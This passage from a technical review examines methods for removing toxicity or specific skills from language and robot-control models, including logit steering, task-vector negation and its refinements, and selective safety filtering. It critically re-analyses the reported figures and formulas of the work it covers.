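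Later work applied the same formula to long chains of reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model trained to check its work and backtrack after mistakes, again subtracting the logits of the same small model without that training. The average score on six tests of mathematics, science and programming rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, compared with 60.2% for a fully fine-tuned version of the 32B model. A steering strength of 1 worked best. Steering slowed generation by about 25%.

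The small helper model limits what steering can achieve. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the steered model scored 19.2% and the helper alone scored 18.8%. With a 7B helper, the score on the 2024 competition rose from 22.5% to 35.8%. Zhang and colleagues also steered models whose vocabularies differ from the helper's by matching each token to the one with the most similar spelling.

Steering also introduced new errors. Some answers repeated the same derivation until they ran out of space. In a puzzle about removing tokens from a stack, the steered model correctly worked out that 21 was a winning position, but then listed it among the losing ones and missed the pattern that would have solved the puzzle.

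### Subtracting an uncensored twin

In proxy-tuning, the coefficients of the three sets of logits are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. They do not add up to 1 in a pilot study by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. The anti-expert, which they call the amateur, was a variant that someone had fine-tuned not to refuse. It also received an instruction to be unhelpful, disrespectful and dishonest, and to answer every question regardless of morals or law. The steered logits were

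z − αz⁻

Hu and colleagues tested this on BeaverTails, a benchmark for the safety and quality of chat models. A guard model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, flagged 12.28% of answers without steering and 6.55% at α = 1. The quality score was the share of answers that GPT-4o rated above its own. For answers that were already harmless before steering, this score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0. Some of the reduction in harm may therefore be due to incoherence, since the guard model is instructed not to count vague answers as harmful.

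Hu and colleagues conclude that steering every token of every answer does too much damage. Their formula may be as much to blame as the practice. Let d = z⁻ − z be the difference between the two models. The anti-expert-only formula from DExperts then becomes

(1 + α)z − αz⁻ = z − αd

whereas the pilot's formula becomes

z − αz⁻ = (1 − α)z − αd

Both subtract the same difference, but the pilot also shrinks the base model's own logits. If the two models produce the same logits, d is zero, and the anti-expert-only formula leaves the base model unchanged at any strength. The pilot's formula multiplies every logit by 1 − α, which brings the probabilities closer together until, at α = 1, every token is equally likely.

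Multiplying logits by 1 − α has the same effect as dividing the temperature by it. Hu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 20 highest-scoring tokens, narrowed further to an 80% nucleus. Suppose that both models give an obvious next word 99% and that nineteen worse ones share the remaining 1% equally. If the sampler applies these settings in the usual order, the obvious word has the following chances:

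| α | Weight on the base logits | Effective temperature | Chance of the obvious word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | almost 0% |

At α = 0.75, a sentence with ten such positions would be correct only about once in 570 attempts. At α = 1, the whole vocabulary is tied, so the sampler's 20 candidates need not include the obvious word.

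Real models never agree exactly, so at α = 1 small differences decide the outcome. Only the ratio of base to anti-expert probability remains. Lu and colleagues also sampled the UniDetox texts from this ratio, but they removed implausible tokens first. Hu and colleagues describe no such cutoff. Their limit of 20 tokens applies after the subtraction, so it can select 20 nonsensical tokens that happen to have high ratios.

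Flattening could therefore account for nearly all of the lost quality at α = 1 and much of it at 0.75, but little at 0.25. Its share can't be estimated more precisely because Hu and colleagues did not test the anti-expert-only formula, and their α also changes the relative strength of the subtraction. Dividing the pilot's formula, (1 − α)z − αd, by 1 − α gives the anti-expert-only formula with a strength of α / (1 − α), so the pilot was in effect using that formula at a higher temperature. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the strength from 1 to 3 and doubles the temperature, and either change can damage the text.

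### One model with three prompts

*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, used coefficients that do add up to 1. It used a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, with no additional training. At each token, the model processed the text with an ordinary prompt, with an instruction to be careful and respectful, and with an instruction to be hostile and demeaning. The last two served as expert and anti-expert. This avoids storing extra models but still requires running the model several times per token.

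Trache compared the anti-expert-only formula with the full DExperts formula at strengths up to 2.2. The results at that strength were:

| Method | MMLU accuracy | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.60% | 3.23 |
| Anti-expert only | 68.48% | 3.32 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 70.22% | 2.96 |

The side effects are small, and including an expert again helps preserve general ability. Even without one, the steered answers were only slightly less probable under the base model than its own answers. This makes it less likely that subtracting an anti-expert is enough to ruin a chat model's text, and more likely that the pilot's flattening and lack of a cutoff caused much of the damage. The comparison is indirect, since a hostile prompt alone probably produces a weaker anti-expert than fine-tuning combined with a hostile prompt.

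The benefits were modest too. Trache used Perspective API to score each answer on six kinds of toxicity, then measured how far these scores were from those of an answer the same user had accepted earlier. At a strength of 2.2, the average distance fell by 12.65% with the expert and 9.58% without it. At 0.25, it rose by 8.65% with the expert and 15.28% without it. Trache warns that the lower perplexity of 2.96 may only reflect shorter or more generic answers.

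### Steering only after an alarm

Because their pilot failed, Hu and colleagues steer only when the guard model finds a problem. The program keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden from the user, and the guard model checks the answer every 20 tokens. If it detects harm, the program deletes the hidden tokens and generates them again with some form of steering, up to five times. One form is the logit contrast from the pilot. Another, called introspection, has the model write a short self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", which becomes part of the answer and influences what follows.

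| Method | Harmful answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast at every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Regenerate flagged text without steering | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Regenerate with contrast, α = 0.5 | 9.17% | 57.70 |
| Regenerate with contrast, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Contrast for the rest of a flagged answer, α = 1 | 3.54% | 45.41 |
| Regenerate with introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Selective steering preserved most of the quality, mainly because it left most answers unsteered. The contrast itself seems to have been just as damaging to the answers it did steer. In the version that steers the whole rest of a flagged answer, quality was 57.44 at α = 0 and 57.78 at α = 0.5, then fell to 51.02 at 0.75 and 45.41 at 1, the strengths where flattening should begin to matter. The total loss of 12 points is about what we would expect if the contrast ruined a fifth of the answers and did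 not affect the rest. Introspection was about as safe as the contrast and kept more of the quality, without needing a second model's logits.

The safety figures overstate how well these methods work, because the guard model that triggered regeneration also graded the final answers. Harmful text that the guard model misses does not trigger regeneration or lower the safety score. If all five attempts fail, the program continues with the answer anyway. Hiding more tokens at a time reduced harmful answers under introspection to about 1%, but users then had to wait for an average of about 120 tokens.

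In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues try to limit how often steering changes an answer that would have been safe anyway. They train a small classifier on the model's hidden activations to predict, after each token, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The program draws a token from the base model and accepts it if this probability stays above a threshold c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest predicted safety if none does. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities from the base model.

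If the predictions were perfect, the threshold would strictly limit unnecessary interventions. Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers to a prompt would be unsafe and c is 0.3. Whenever the probability of safety drops below 0.3, fewer than 3 in 10 continuations from that point will end safely. For every 3 safe answers that ever drop this low, there must be at least 7 unsafe ones. Only 10 answers are unsafe in total, so at most 4.3 safe answers can trigger the filter, or 4.8% of the 90. The general limit for a prompt whose answers are safe with probability p is

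(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

Real predictions are imperfect, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold by checking how often it would have disturbed safe answers to a separate set of prompts. The limit then holds on average for any classifier, but only if future prompts resemble those.

A strict limit on how many safe answers could be disturbed left little room to improve safety. On one set of prompts, 84% of the base model's answers were harmless. The share was 83% with a threshold that disturbed at most 5% of safe answers, 89.5% with a limit of 25%, and 93.5% with a limit of 45%. An intervention can be as small as replacing one token, and the filtered answers stayed closer to the originals than those of three rival methods, which altered every answer. At the same level of safety, the filtered answers were about as helpful as the rivals', and in some cases more helpful. However,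 helping with a crime counts as helpful under this measure, so some loss of helpfulness is desirable.

The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training the classifier and judged the final answers, so these scores also favour the method. Even so, on BeaverTails the classifier recognised only 53% of unsafe answers from their first quarter and 71% from their second quarter. Filtering also occasionally made a safe answer unsafe. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about the history of the term. The filtered version also began by declining, but after the filter changed its wording, it described what such a device contains.

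## Separating toxicity from useful knowledge in LLaMA-2

A model needs grammar to write a convincing insult. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that an anti-expert therefore contains useful skills as well as the unwanted behaviour, and that plain negation subtracts both. Several later methods try to remove the useful skills from the task vector before subtracting it.

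Hu and colleagues treat the direction midway between an expert's and an anti-expert's weight changes as general language ability, and subtract only the rest of the anti-expert's changes. They tested this on LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first generation of LLaMA models, with 200 instructions, half of them toxic. The expert alone gave 25 toxic responses. Subtracting all of the anti-expert's changes reduced this to 20 before stronger settings made the text repetitive, while their method reduced it to 12. With so few responses, the gap between 20 and 12 could be due to chance.

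### Finding what task vectors share

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad et al., 2025) compares the toxic task vector with those of other models fine-tuned from the same base. Whatever the toxic vector shares with, for example, a physics model's vector is probably not toxicity, so the method subtracts only the unshared part.

It works on one layer at a time. A layer's share of the task vector is a matrix W, and the columns of W determine in which directions fine-tuning can change the layer's output. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the matrix as

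W = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions that together cover every column of W. The matrix P = UUᵀ then acts as a filter. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies in those directions and deletes everything else.

To compare two task vectors, the program multiplies their filters, P₁P₂. A direction that both task vectors contain passes through unchanged, which gives it an eigenvalue of 1 (the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction). A direction that only one of them contains gets 0. In between, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between the closest directions in the two vectors. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. If P_shared is the filter for all the shared directions, the toxic vector splits into

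W_shared = P_shared W and W_unique = W − W_shared

and the edit subtracts λW_unique from the base weights. The program repeats the procedure with one comparison model after another.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, where the first affects how the model lays out an answer and the second affects insults. Fine-tuning on toxic text changes the weights by a matrix with columns (3, 4) and (1, 2), so it can alter both numbers. Fine-tuning on physics problems changes them by a matrix with columns (2, 0) and (5, 0), which can alter only the first. The two changes therefore share the direction of the first number, and the toxic column (3, 4) splits into a shared part (3, 0) and a unique part (0, 4). With λ = 0.5, plain negation subtracts (1.5, 2) from that column of the base weights, while the refined version subtracts (0, 2). Both weaken the insults equally, but plain negation also disturbs the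 layout.

In this example, the toxic columns cover the whole plane, so any direction in the physics vector would count as shared. If the physics vector covered the plane too, nothing would be left to subtract. Ordinary fine-tuning changes almost every direction at least slightly, so a program has to discard the negligible changes first. Damirchi and colleagues describe the 0.85 threshold as the method's only setting, so it is unclear how small a change they treated as negligible.

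### Results on LLaMA-2-7B

Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B separately on toxic text from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, then measured toxicity on the test sets of both datasets. The control tasks were arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), difficult reasoning questions (BBH), MMLU, and questions in several languages (TydiQA).

Most of the figures for rival methods come from *Model Surgery* (2024), whose own method is the strongest of them. It trains a simple classifier to recognise toxicity in the model's hidden activations, uses the classifier to find the rows of weights most closely tied to toxic text, and shifts only those rows.

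| Method | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control average | TydiQA | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 | 48.1 | 41.7 | 39.0 | 14.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7 | 34.4 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 27.5 | 9.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 73.5 | 14.6 | 35.6 | 49.1 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Plain negation | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 | 43.4 | 37.8 | 30.1 | 14.7 |
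| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 | 45.6 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 14.4 |
| Refined negation | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 / 34.7 | 44.4 / 48.1 | 39.5 / 39.7 | 37.8 / 36.3 | 14.9 / 14.5 |

The paired figures in the last row belong to the two toxic vectors, so the row's two toxicity scores apparently come from different edited models. In practice, one model would need to work on both benchmarks, but the table doesn't show how well either edit works on the other benchmark.

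Refined negation was clearly better than plain negation. It left much less toxicity on both benchmarks and lowered average control accuracy by at most 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 for plain negation. The table reports plain negation at only one strength, but another strength would probably not change which method is better, since a weaker edit should leave even more toxicity and a stronger one should lower control accuracy even further. The paper's headline figure of a 47% reduction on ToxiGen is a drop of 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original score.

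Refined negation's advantage over Model Surgery is less clear. It did better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, and it lost about 2 points on MMLU, where Model Surgery lost none. Supervised fine-tuning even raised the ToxiGen score, which *Model Surgery* attributes to toxic training examples mislabelled as non-toxic.

All four control tasks test answers, and Damirchi and colleagues report no fluency or variety scores for the edited LLaMA-2. The model could therefore have become more repetitive, as the UniDetox models did. *Model Surgery* does report corpus perplexity, which rose from 5.83 to 6.02 for Mistral-7B and from 7.51 to 8.02 for CodeLLaMA-7B.

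### How strongly to subtract, and compared with what

Damirchi and colleagues also varied the strength of the subtraction. Increasing it kept lowering toxicity, but beyond a certain point performance on the control tasks got worse. Some of their tests used strengths between 4.5 and 5, far above the 0 to 1 range that Ilharco and colleagues searched. The unique part is shorter than the whole vector, so it plausibly needs more scaling to have the same effect.

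Performance on the control tasks declined most slowly when the program used every available comparison model, and fastest when it used only two, Meta's own chat model and an uncensored variant. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that a larger pool isolates toxicity better. A simpler explanation is that each additional comparison removes more from the toxic vector, and a shorter vector does less damage at the same strength, whatever the comparison removed. Comparing pools at equal toxicity instead of equal strength would help distinguish these explanations. Pool size can't be the only factor, though, because a pool containing only Meta's chat model apparently did less harm than the pool of two.

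The threshold involves a similar trade-off. At 0.8, the method treated more of the toxic vector as shared, which kept the control tasks stable but left more toxicity. When the threshold was too high, the method wrongly classified shared directions as unique, and control accuracy fell sharply as the strength increased.

Damirchi and colleagues describe the comparison models as unrelated to toxic text. Their text mentions seven, but the appendix lists ten, including models trained on clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire and text in 500 languages. Two of the ten are uncensored chat models. If the toxic vector and an uncensored model both encode a greater tendency to write offensive text, the method will classify that tendency as shared and leave it in place.

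### Ethos: judging by the size of the change

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, need no comparison models. They assume that a pre-trained model already has plenty of general knowledge, so more fine-tuning barely changes it, while unfamiliar toxic material causes large changes. Ethos first fine-tunes the base model on harmless comments and breaks the resulting weights down into principal components, which are perpendicular directions found by singular value decomposition. It then expresses the toxic task vector in terms of these components and sets every entry below 3% of the largest one to zero. The edited weights are

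θ_new = θ + τ_harmless − λτ_filtered

where τ_harmless is the task vector from the harmless comments. Gao and colleagues tested this on OPT-1.3B with λ = 0.6.

| Edit | Toxic outputs | Corpus perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Plain negation | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Harmless vector added, no filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Harmless vector and filter (Ethos) | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Filter only | 1.5% | 16.6 |

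Almost all of the benefit comes from the harmless vector. Adding it cancels nearly the whole rise in perplexity, while the filter alone has almost no effect. This applies the DExperts approach to weights, with an expert that restores what subtracting the anti-expert would otherwise remove. The version with no filter did nearly as well, although Gao and colleagues argue that the harmless vector is needed to align the components properly before filtering. On LLaMA-2-7B, which they had first trained to follow instructions, the filter reduced toxic responses from 12 to 10 out of 200.

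Some of the effect of Hu and colleagues' method also comes from its expert. Suppose the expert's weight change is (5, 0) and the anti-expert's is (3, 4). The direction midway between them is (2, 1), and removing it from (3, 4) leaves (−1, 2). Subtracting this from the expert's change gives (6, −2), so the subtraction strengthens the expert's change by a fifth as well as opposing the anti-expert's.

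### ProFS: comparing pairs of sentences

ProFS, which Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, does not fine-tune an anti-expert at all. It passes 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtracts their internal representations, layer by layer. The non-toxic sentences came from Wikipedia, and PPLM generated the toxic counterparts. Singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which the two sets differ. On GPT-2 Medium, the first two directions corresponded to swear words, while the third and fourth corresponded to topics such as "nation" and "globalization". Uppaal and colleagues therefore removed only the first two, using

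W_new = (I − P_toxic)W

where W now stands for the base model's own weights and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If a column of W is (3, 4) and the toxic direction is vertical, the column becomes (3, 0). Negation can push a model past this point, but a projection stops at zero and needs no steering strength.

ProFS lowered the toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8, while corpus perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. DExperts reached a toxicity score of 13.9 in the same comparison, but Uppaal and colleagues judged its text not fluent enough. ProFS also tolerated bad labels. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels on half of the pairs hardly changed the result, because a swap reverses the difference between the two sentences but leaves it on the same line. However, the method finds whatever distinguishes the two sets of sentences and doesn't identify which end of the line is toxic, so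 someone has to check what the directions mean.

One step in ProFS gives unusually direct evidence that a shared direction can be useful. ProFS looks for toxic directions in the differences between the model's representations of toxic and non-toxic sentences. It first removes the average direction of the non-toxic sentences from these differences, so that the edit leaves that direction intact. This direction corresponds to commas, "the" and other very frequent tokens. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step, toxicity fell further, to 9.9, but perplexity tripled to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, continuing "The quick brown fox" with "urchin (Phacronictes alb".

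### When the control task decides the winner

An October 2026 experiment by Park and Cho shows how much the choice of control task matters. They compared their edit, which reverses the effect of fine-tuning on a classifier's outputs, with ordinary weight negation on four CLIP-like models and eight tasks, using each model's own fine-tuned version. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and ImageNet served as control tasks. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

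| Method | Strength | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight negation | 0.5 | 22.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Output-based edit | 0.5 | 24.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Weight negation | 1.0 | 30.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Output-based edit | 0.75 | 31.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Output-based edit | 1.0 | 36.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

Strength means something different in each method, so the fairest comparison is between settings that remove about the same amount from the target task. When both methods removed 30 to 32 points, weight negation lost 13.4 points on CIFAR-100 and the output-based edit lost only 1.4. But weight negation did slightly better on ImageNet, the only control task Ilharco and colleagues used, so on that evidence alone it would look like the more selective method.

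Park and Cho explain the ImageNet result by saying that their edit applies one transformation to every image, including kinds it was never fitted to, while a weight edit stays closer to what the task changed. The drop in CIFAR-100 accuracy fits less well with the idea that weight negation is local. Ordinary fine-tuning on traffic signs also lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy, by an average of 31 points, so moving the weights either way along the fine-tuning direction can be harmful.

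### Does "shared" mean "useful"?

Damirchi and colleagues found mixed evidence in experiments with images. They adapted CLIP to one task at a time by combining task vectors from nine other tasks. Average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 58.3% with the whole vectors, 61.5% with only the shared parts and 55.3% with only the unique parts. The shared parts helped more, but they also had more adjustable coefficients, one for each pair of vectors. The unique parts alone added almost 9 points, so subtracting what is unique to a vector can also remove useful knowledge.

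With an image generator, they discarded the parts that the style vectors shared. Adding four whole vectors, three for anime and one for pixel art, degraded the pictures and erased the pixel style. Adding only the unique parts preserved all four styles. The shared part may have been damaging only because it was added four times.

Overlap means that several training runs changed the same directions, which could reflect grammar, a common answer format or a bad habit. The most direct test on LLaMA-2 would subtract only the shared part. If it carries general ability, control accuracy should fall while toxicity stays about the same. Another test would protect the same number of randomly chosen directions instead of the shared ones. If this preserved control accuracy equally well, the benefit would come from making a smaller edit. The control tasks should also include some related to toxicity, such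 as recognising abuse or summarising a harassment complaint, because arithmetic can't reveal whether the model has lost knowledge about toxicity.

*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) includes a random control of this kind for a projection method similar to ProFS. Removing random directions from Qwen3-4B-Base and GPT-J did not meaningfully reduce toxicity, so the directions the method selects do matter for toxicity. Removing more of the selected directions reduced toxicity further but also weakened the models' general abilities, which suggests that even directions chosen for their toxicity contain something useful.

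## Removing one skill from a robot-control model

A vision-language-action model is a generative model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and produces a robot arm's next movement instead of text. Some of these models work almost exactly like a language model. For example, OpenVLA picks tokens from its vocabulary, and a program converts them into seven numbers that control the arm and its gripper (Ranjan and Polyzou, *VLA-Forget*, 2026).

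Each movement changes what the robot's camera records next, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. This can happen in generated text too, but a robot either completes its task or fails, so even a small side effect of steering can make the whole task fail. If an edit gave the robot a 0.3% chance of a fatal mistake at every step, it would complete a 200-step task only 55% of the time. *MergeVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that merging the weights of robot models trained on different tasks produced a model that could not complete any of those tasks, although such merging often works for language models.

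### Ten tasks and ten task vectors

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (August 2026) audits task-vector negation in robot models. It tests whether an edit removes the intended skill and leaves the others alone, a property called locality. The base model was a version of MergeVLA with about 1.4 billion parameters that had learned ten tasks in a simulated scene with a stove, a cabinet, a bowl and a few other objects.

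To make the task vectors, the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a common starting model, each on a single task. In this setting, an anti-expert is simply a model that is good at the skill to be removed. Each vector covers three components: the vision-language part that processes the images and the instruction, the action head that turns the result into movements, and a small projector that feeds in readings of the robot's own position. The edit is

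θ_new = θ_multitask − α(θ_anti-expert − θ_start)

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned their anti-expert from the same GPT-2 model they edited. Here, the multitask model and the anti-expert come from separate training runs, so the subtraction can work only if both models store the skill in a similar way.

The researchers first used α = 1 for all ten skills. For the five most promising ones, they then chose the smallest strength that reduced the target to 0%, favoring the best control results when they had a choice. The rule for GPT-2 was nearly the reverse, since it fixed the acceptable damage rather than the amount of removal.

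### What each subtraction did

The robot attempted every task 20 times after each edit. Before editing, it succeeded at least 95% of the time on all ten. With α = 1, the results were:

| Skill subtracted | Success at that skill | Average of the other nine | Worst of the other nine | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0% | 44% | 0% | Separation |
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 0% | 64% | 0% | Separation |
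| Open the top drawer, put the bowl inside | 5% | 51% | 0% | Separation |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 0% | 64% | 5% | Separation |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 15% | 63% | 5% | Separation |
| Bowl on the stove | 100% | 44% | 5% | Resistant |
| Bowl on the cabinet | 30% | 9% | 0% | Resistant |
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 37% | 0% | Resistant |
| Bowl on the plate | 0% | 0% | 0% | Global collapse |
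| Wine bottle on the rack | 0% | 0% | 0% | Global collapse |

The researchers counted the target skill as suppressed if its success rate was 20% or lower, and as resistant if it stayed above 20%. When the target was suppressed, they called the result "separation" if the other nine skills still averaged at least 40% success, and "global collapse" if they did not.

The label "separation" overstates the result, because each edit described that way nearly or completely disabled at least one other skill. The edits in the three "resistant" cases also harmed other skills. The researchers write that those skills stayed high, but in their figures they averaged only 44%, 9% and 37%.

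In an earlier test with four of the tasks, the researchers subtracted the middle-drawer vector. The robot still put the bowl on the stove every time, but it never managed to open the top drawer and put the bowl inside. The two drawer tasks plausibly share movements. The top-drawer task is also fragile in general, since a random edit of the same size lowered its success rate from 95% to 40%. It is harder to explain why success at putting the wine bottle on the cabinet fell from 100% to 15% after the subtraction.

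### How firm the groups are

Raising the cutoff for the other skills from 40% to 45% moves the middle drawer, where those skills average 43.9%, from separation to global collapse. The separation group then shrinks from five to four, the global collapse group grows from two to three, and the resistant group stays at three. Raising the cutoff for the target from 20% to 30% would move "bowl on the cabinet" from resistant to global collapse.

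The edit's strength, α, matters more. At α = 0.75, only one of the five separation targets was suppressed. At 1.25, success on two of the three resistant skills fell to 5% or less, and at 1.5 it was 0% on all eight skills in this test because the edit had broken the whole model. Retraining an anti-expert can also change the result. With three separately trained anti-experts for the middle drawer, success at α = 1 was 0%, 5% and 70%, the last of which would count as resistant.

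The researchers then tested the five separation skills at their selected strengths, from 20 new starting positions:

| Skill subtracted | α | Success at that skill | Share of success the other nine kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% |
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0% | 65% |
| Open the top drawer, put the bowl inside | 1.0 | 0% | 48% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.0 | 0% | 65% |
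| Cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% |

The removal worked in all five cases, though 0 successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%. The cream cheese result shows a risk in the selection rule. At α = 1, the robot still completed that task in 3 of 20 attempts, and eliminating those last successes also removed nearly all of its other abilities.

Editing fewer components might avoid some of the damage. For the middle drawer at α = 1, subtracting only the vision-language part removed the skill as completely as subtracting the whole task vector, and average success on three other tasks was 70% instead of 38%. Subtracting only the action head left success on the target task at 80%. The action-head parts of different task vectors are more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 compared with 0.014 for the vision-language parts. The action-head parts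 may encode movements that many tasks need, like the shared components that researchers protected in LLaMA-2.

Methods that train on examples can do better than negation, but not all do. Removing the middle-drawer skill by gradient ascent alone made the robot fail at everything. Combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on the other tasks left the success rate on those tasks at 88%, compared with 74% for negation and 96% for a model retrained without the skill. A similar combined method reached only 66%. Negation also needs no data or training once the task vectors exist.

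### The bowl that stayed on the stove

Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the stove did not affect that skill but severely damaged others. For example, the success rate for opening the middle drawer fell to 20%. The vector was about as long as the others, so a weak edit cannot explain why the skill was unaffected.

The researchers suggest that the vector points in a different direction from the one in which the multitask model stores this skill. To test for such a mismatch, they subtracted a small amount of a task's vector and compared how much the model's internal activations changed on that task and on the others. The ratio was 0.86 for putting the bowl on the stove, tied for the lowest of the ten tasks. But it was 1.03 for turning on the stove, which was equally resistant to removal, so the explanation is incomplete. The researchers also point out that subtracting the bowl-on-stove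 and top-drawer vectors together reduced success on the bowl task to 0%. This is weak support, because both control tasks in that test also fell to 0%.

Results from other models suggest that the resistance has little to do with the task. Negation reduced success on the same skill from 90% to 0% in OpenVLA and from 95% to 0% in π0.5, a model that produces movements by gradually refining random numbers. The effect of negating other skills also varied between models. Subtracting "bowl on the plate" destroyed every skill in MergeVLA, but in π0.5 the three other skills tested still averaged 68% success.

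### Subtracting and adding the same vector

If the damage from an edit depended only on its size, adding a task vector would do as much damage as subtracting it. The researchers tested this with the middle-drawer vector and compared it with other edits. The size of each edit is measured relative to the length of that vector.

| Edit to the multitask model | Size | Middle drawer | Bowl on the stove |
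|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Subtract the drawer vector | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Add the drawer vector | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Random direction | 1 | 75% | 95% |
| Add half of the drawer and half of the stove vector | 0.71 | 90% | 100% |
| Add both vectors in full | 1.4 | 0% | 5% |

Subtraction and addition change every weight by the same amount, so the gap between 0% and 50% must come from the direction of the change. With 20 attempts each, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The control's 100% is less impressive because it comes from a single task, putting the bowl on the stove, and that skill is unusually hard to damage. Across all nine controls, the same subtraction left an average success rate of 44%.

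The size of the edit also matters. Adding a skill's own vector to a model that already had the skill cut its success by almost half, possibly because the movements overshot. An arm that reaches too far misses the handle, as does one that stops short, whereas raising the logit for an insult in a language model simply produces more insults. Adding both skills' vectors in full, an edit about 1.4 times as large, ruined both skills.

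The effect of an edit also depends on the model being edited. Adding half of each vector barely harmed the multitask model, but the untrained starting model scored 0% on both tasks after the same edit. With a full drawer vector, the starting model scored 95% on the drawer task, so half a vector was probably too little to teach a skill from scratch.

### Removing several skills together

The sum of k perpendicular task vectors of equal length is √k times as long as each vector. The researchers therefore subtracted k vectors at a strength of 1/√k, which keeps the total size of the edit about the same for any k.

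Removing two skills this way, opening the middle drawer and putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, left the remaining skills with a 10% success rate. Removing three or more left the robot unable to do anything. When only one skill was removed, at roughly the same subtraction strength, success on three control tasks was about 75% for the drawer and 80% to 90% for the bottle. The sets of control tasks differ, but removing both skills clearly did more damage than the sum of the two separate removals.

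The researchers also subtracted the two vectors one after the other at full strength, which disabled all four tasks they tested. This is the same as subtracting the sum of the vectors, since (θ − τ₁) − τ₂ = θ − (τ₁ + τ₂). The order makes no difference, and the total edit is larger.

They then tried to reduce interference by making the vectors perpendicular, either to each other or to the vectors of the skills they wanted to keep. At α = 1, success rates for both targets and the control still fell to 0%. At α = 0.5, the control stayed at 100%, but the targets kept success rates of 15% to 40%. This helped so little because the vectors were already nearly perpendicular, so the adjustment barely changed them. The vision-language parts account for about 97% of the vectors' squared length, and their cosine similarities were between 0.003 and 0.018 before the adjustment.

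Joint removal can work in some models. *CATA* (2026) describes a method that combines task vectors while resolving conflicts between their signs. In an image classifier, the method removed ten categories one after another and kept accuracy on the rest fairly stable, while plain averaging of the vectors was not enough. But that problem is easier, because ten categories are only 1% of the thousand in ImageNet, while two skills are a fifth of what this robot could do.

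### What could apply to text models

The result about angles seems the most likely to carry over to models outside robotics, because nothing about it is specific to robots. The robot vectors were nearly perpendicular in all four collections of tasks in the audit, but the average success rate on the other skills ranged from 6% to 62%. This is further evidence against the idea that perpendicular task vectors barely interfere with each other.

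Similarity of behaviour may matter more. The average of 6% comes from tasks in which the robot always picks up an object and puts it in a basket. This fits Li and colleagues' theorem that similar tasks are hard to separate. In their own experiments, they measured similarity by comparing the outputs of fine-tuned models, which can reveal overlap that isn't visible in the weights. Separating polite from toxic answers could be hard in text models for the same reason.

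The severity of the damage is more likely to depend on the setting. A wrong movement often makes a robot fail its task, while a short text continuation can still be acceptable with an odd word in it. Robot models may also learn fixed routes instead of flexible skills. *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0* (2025) describes a model that can put cream cheese in a bowl and a bowl on a cabinet, but cannot put the cream cheese on the cabinet. OpenVLA, the model in the audit that most resembles a text generator, had milder side effects. Its other skills averaged 51% after negation, down from 60%, although most of these figures rest on only ten attempts. Long proofs and computer programs are more like robot tasks than 20-token continuations are, because one error can ruin the whole result.

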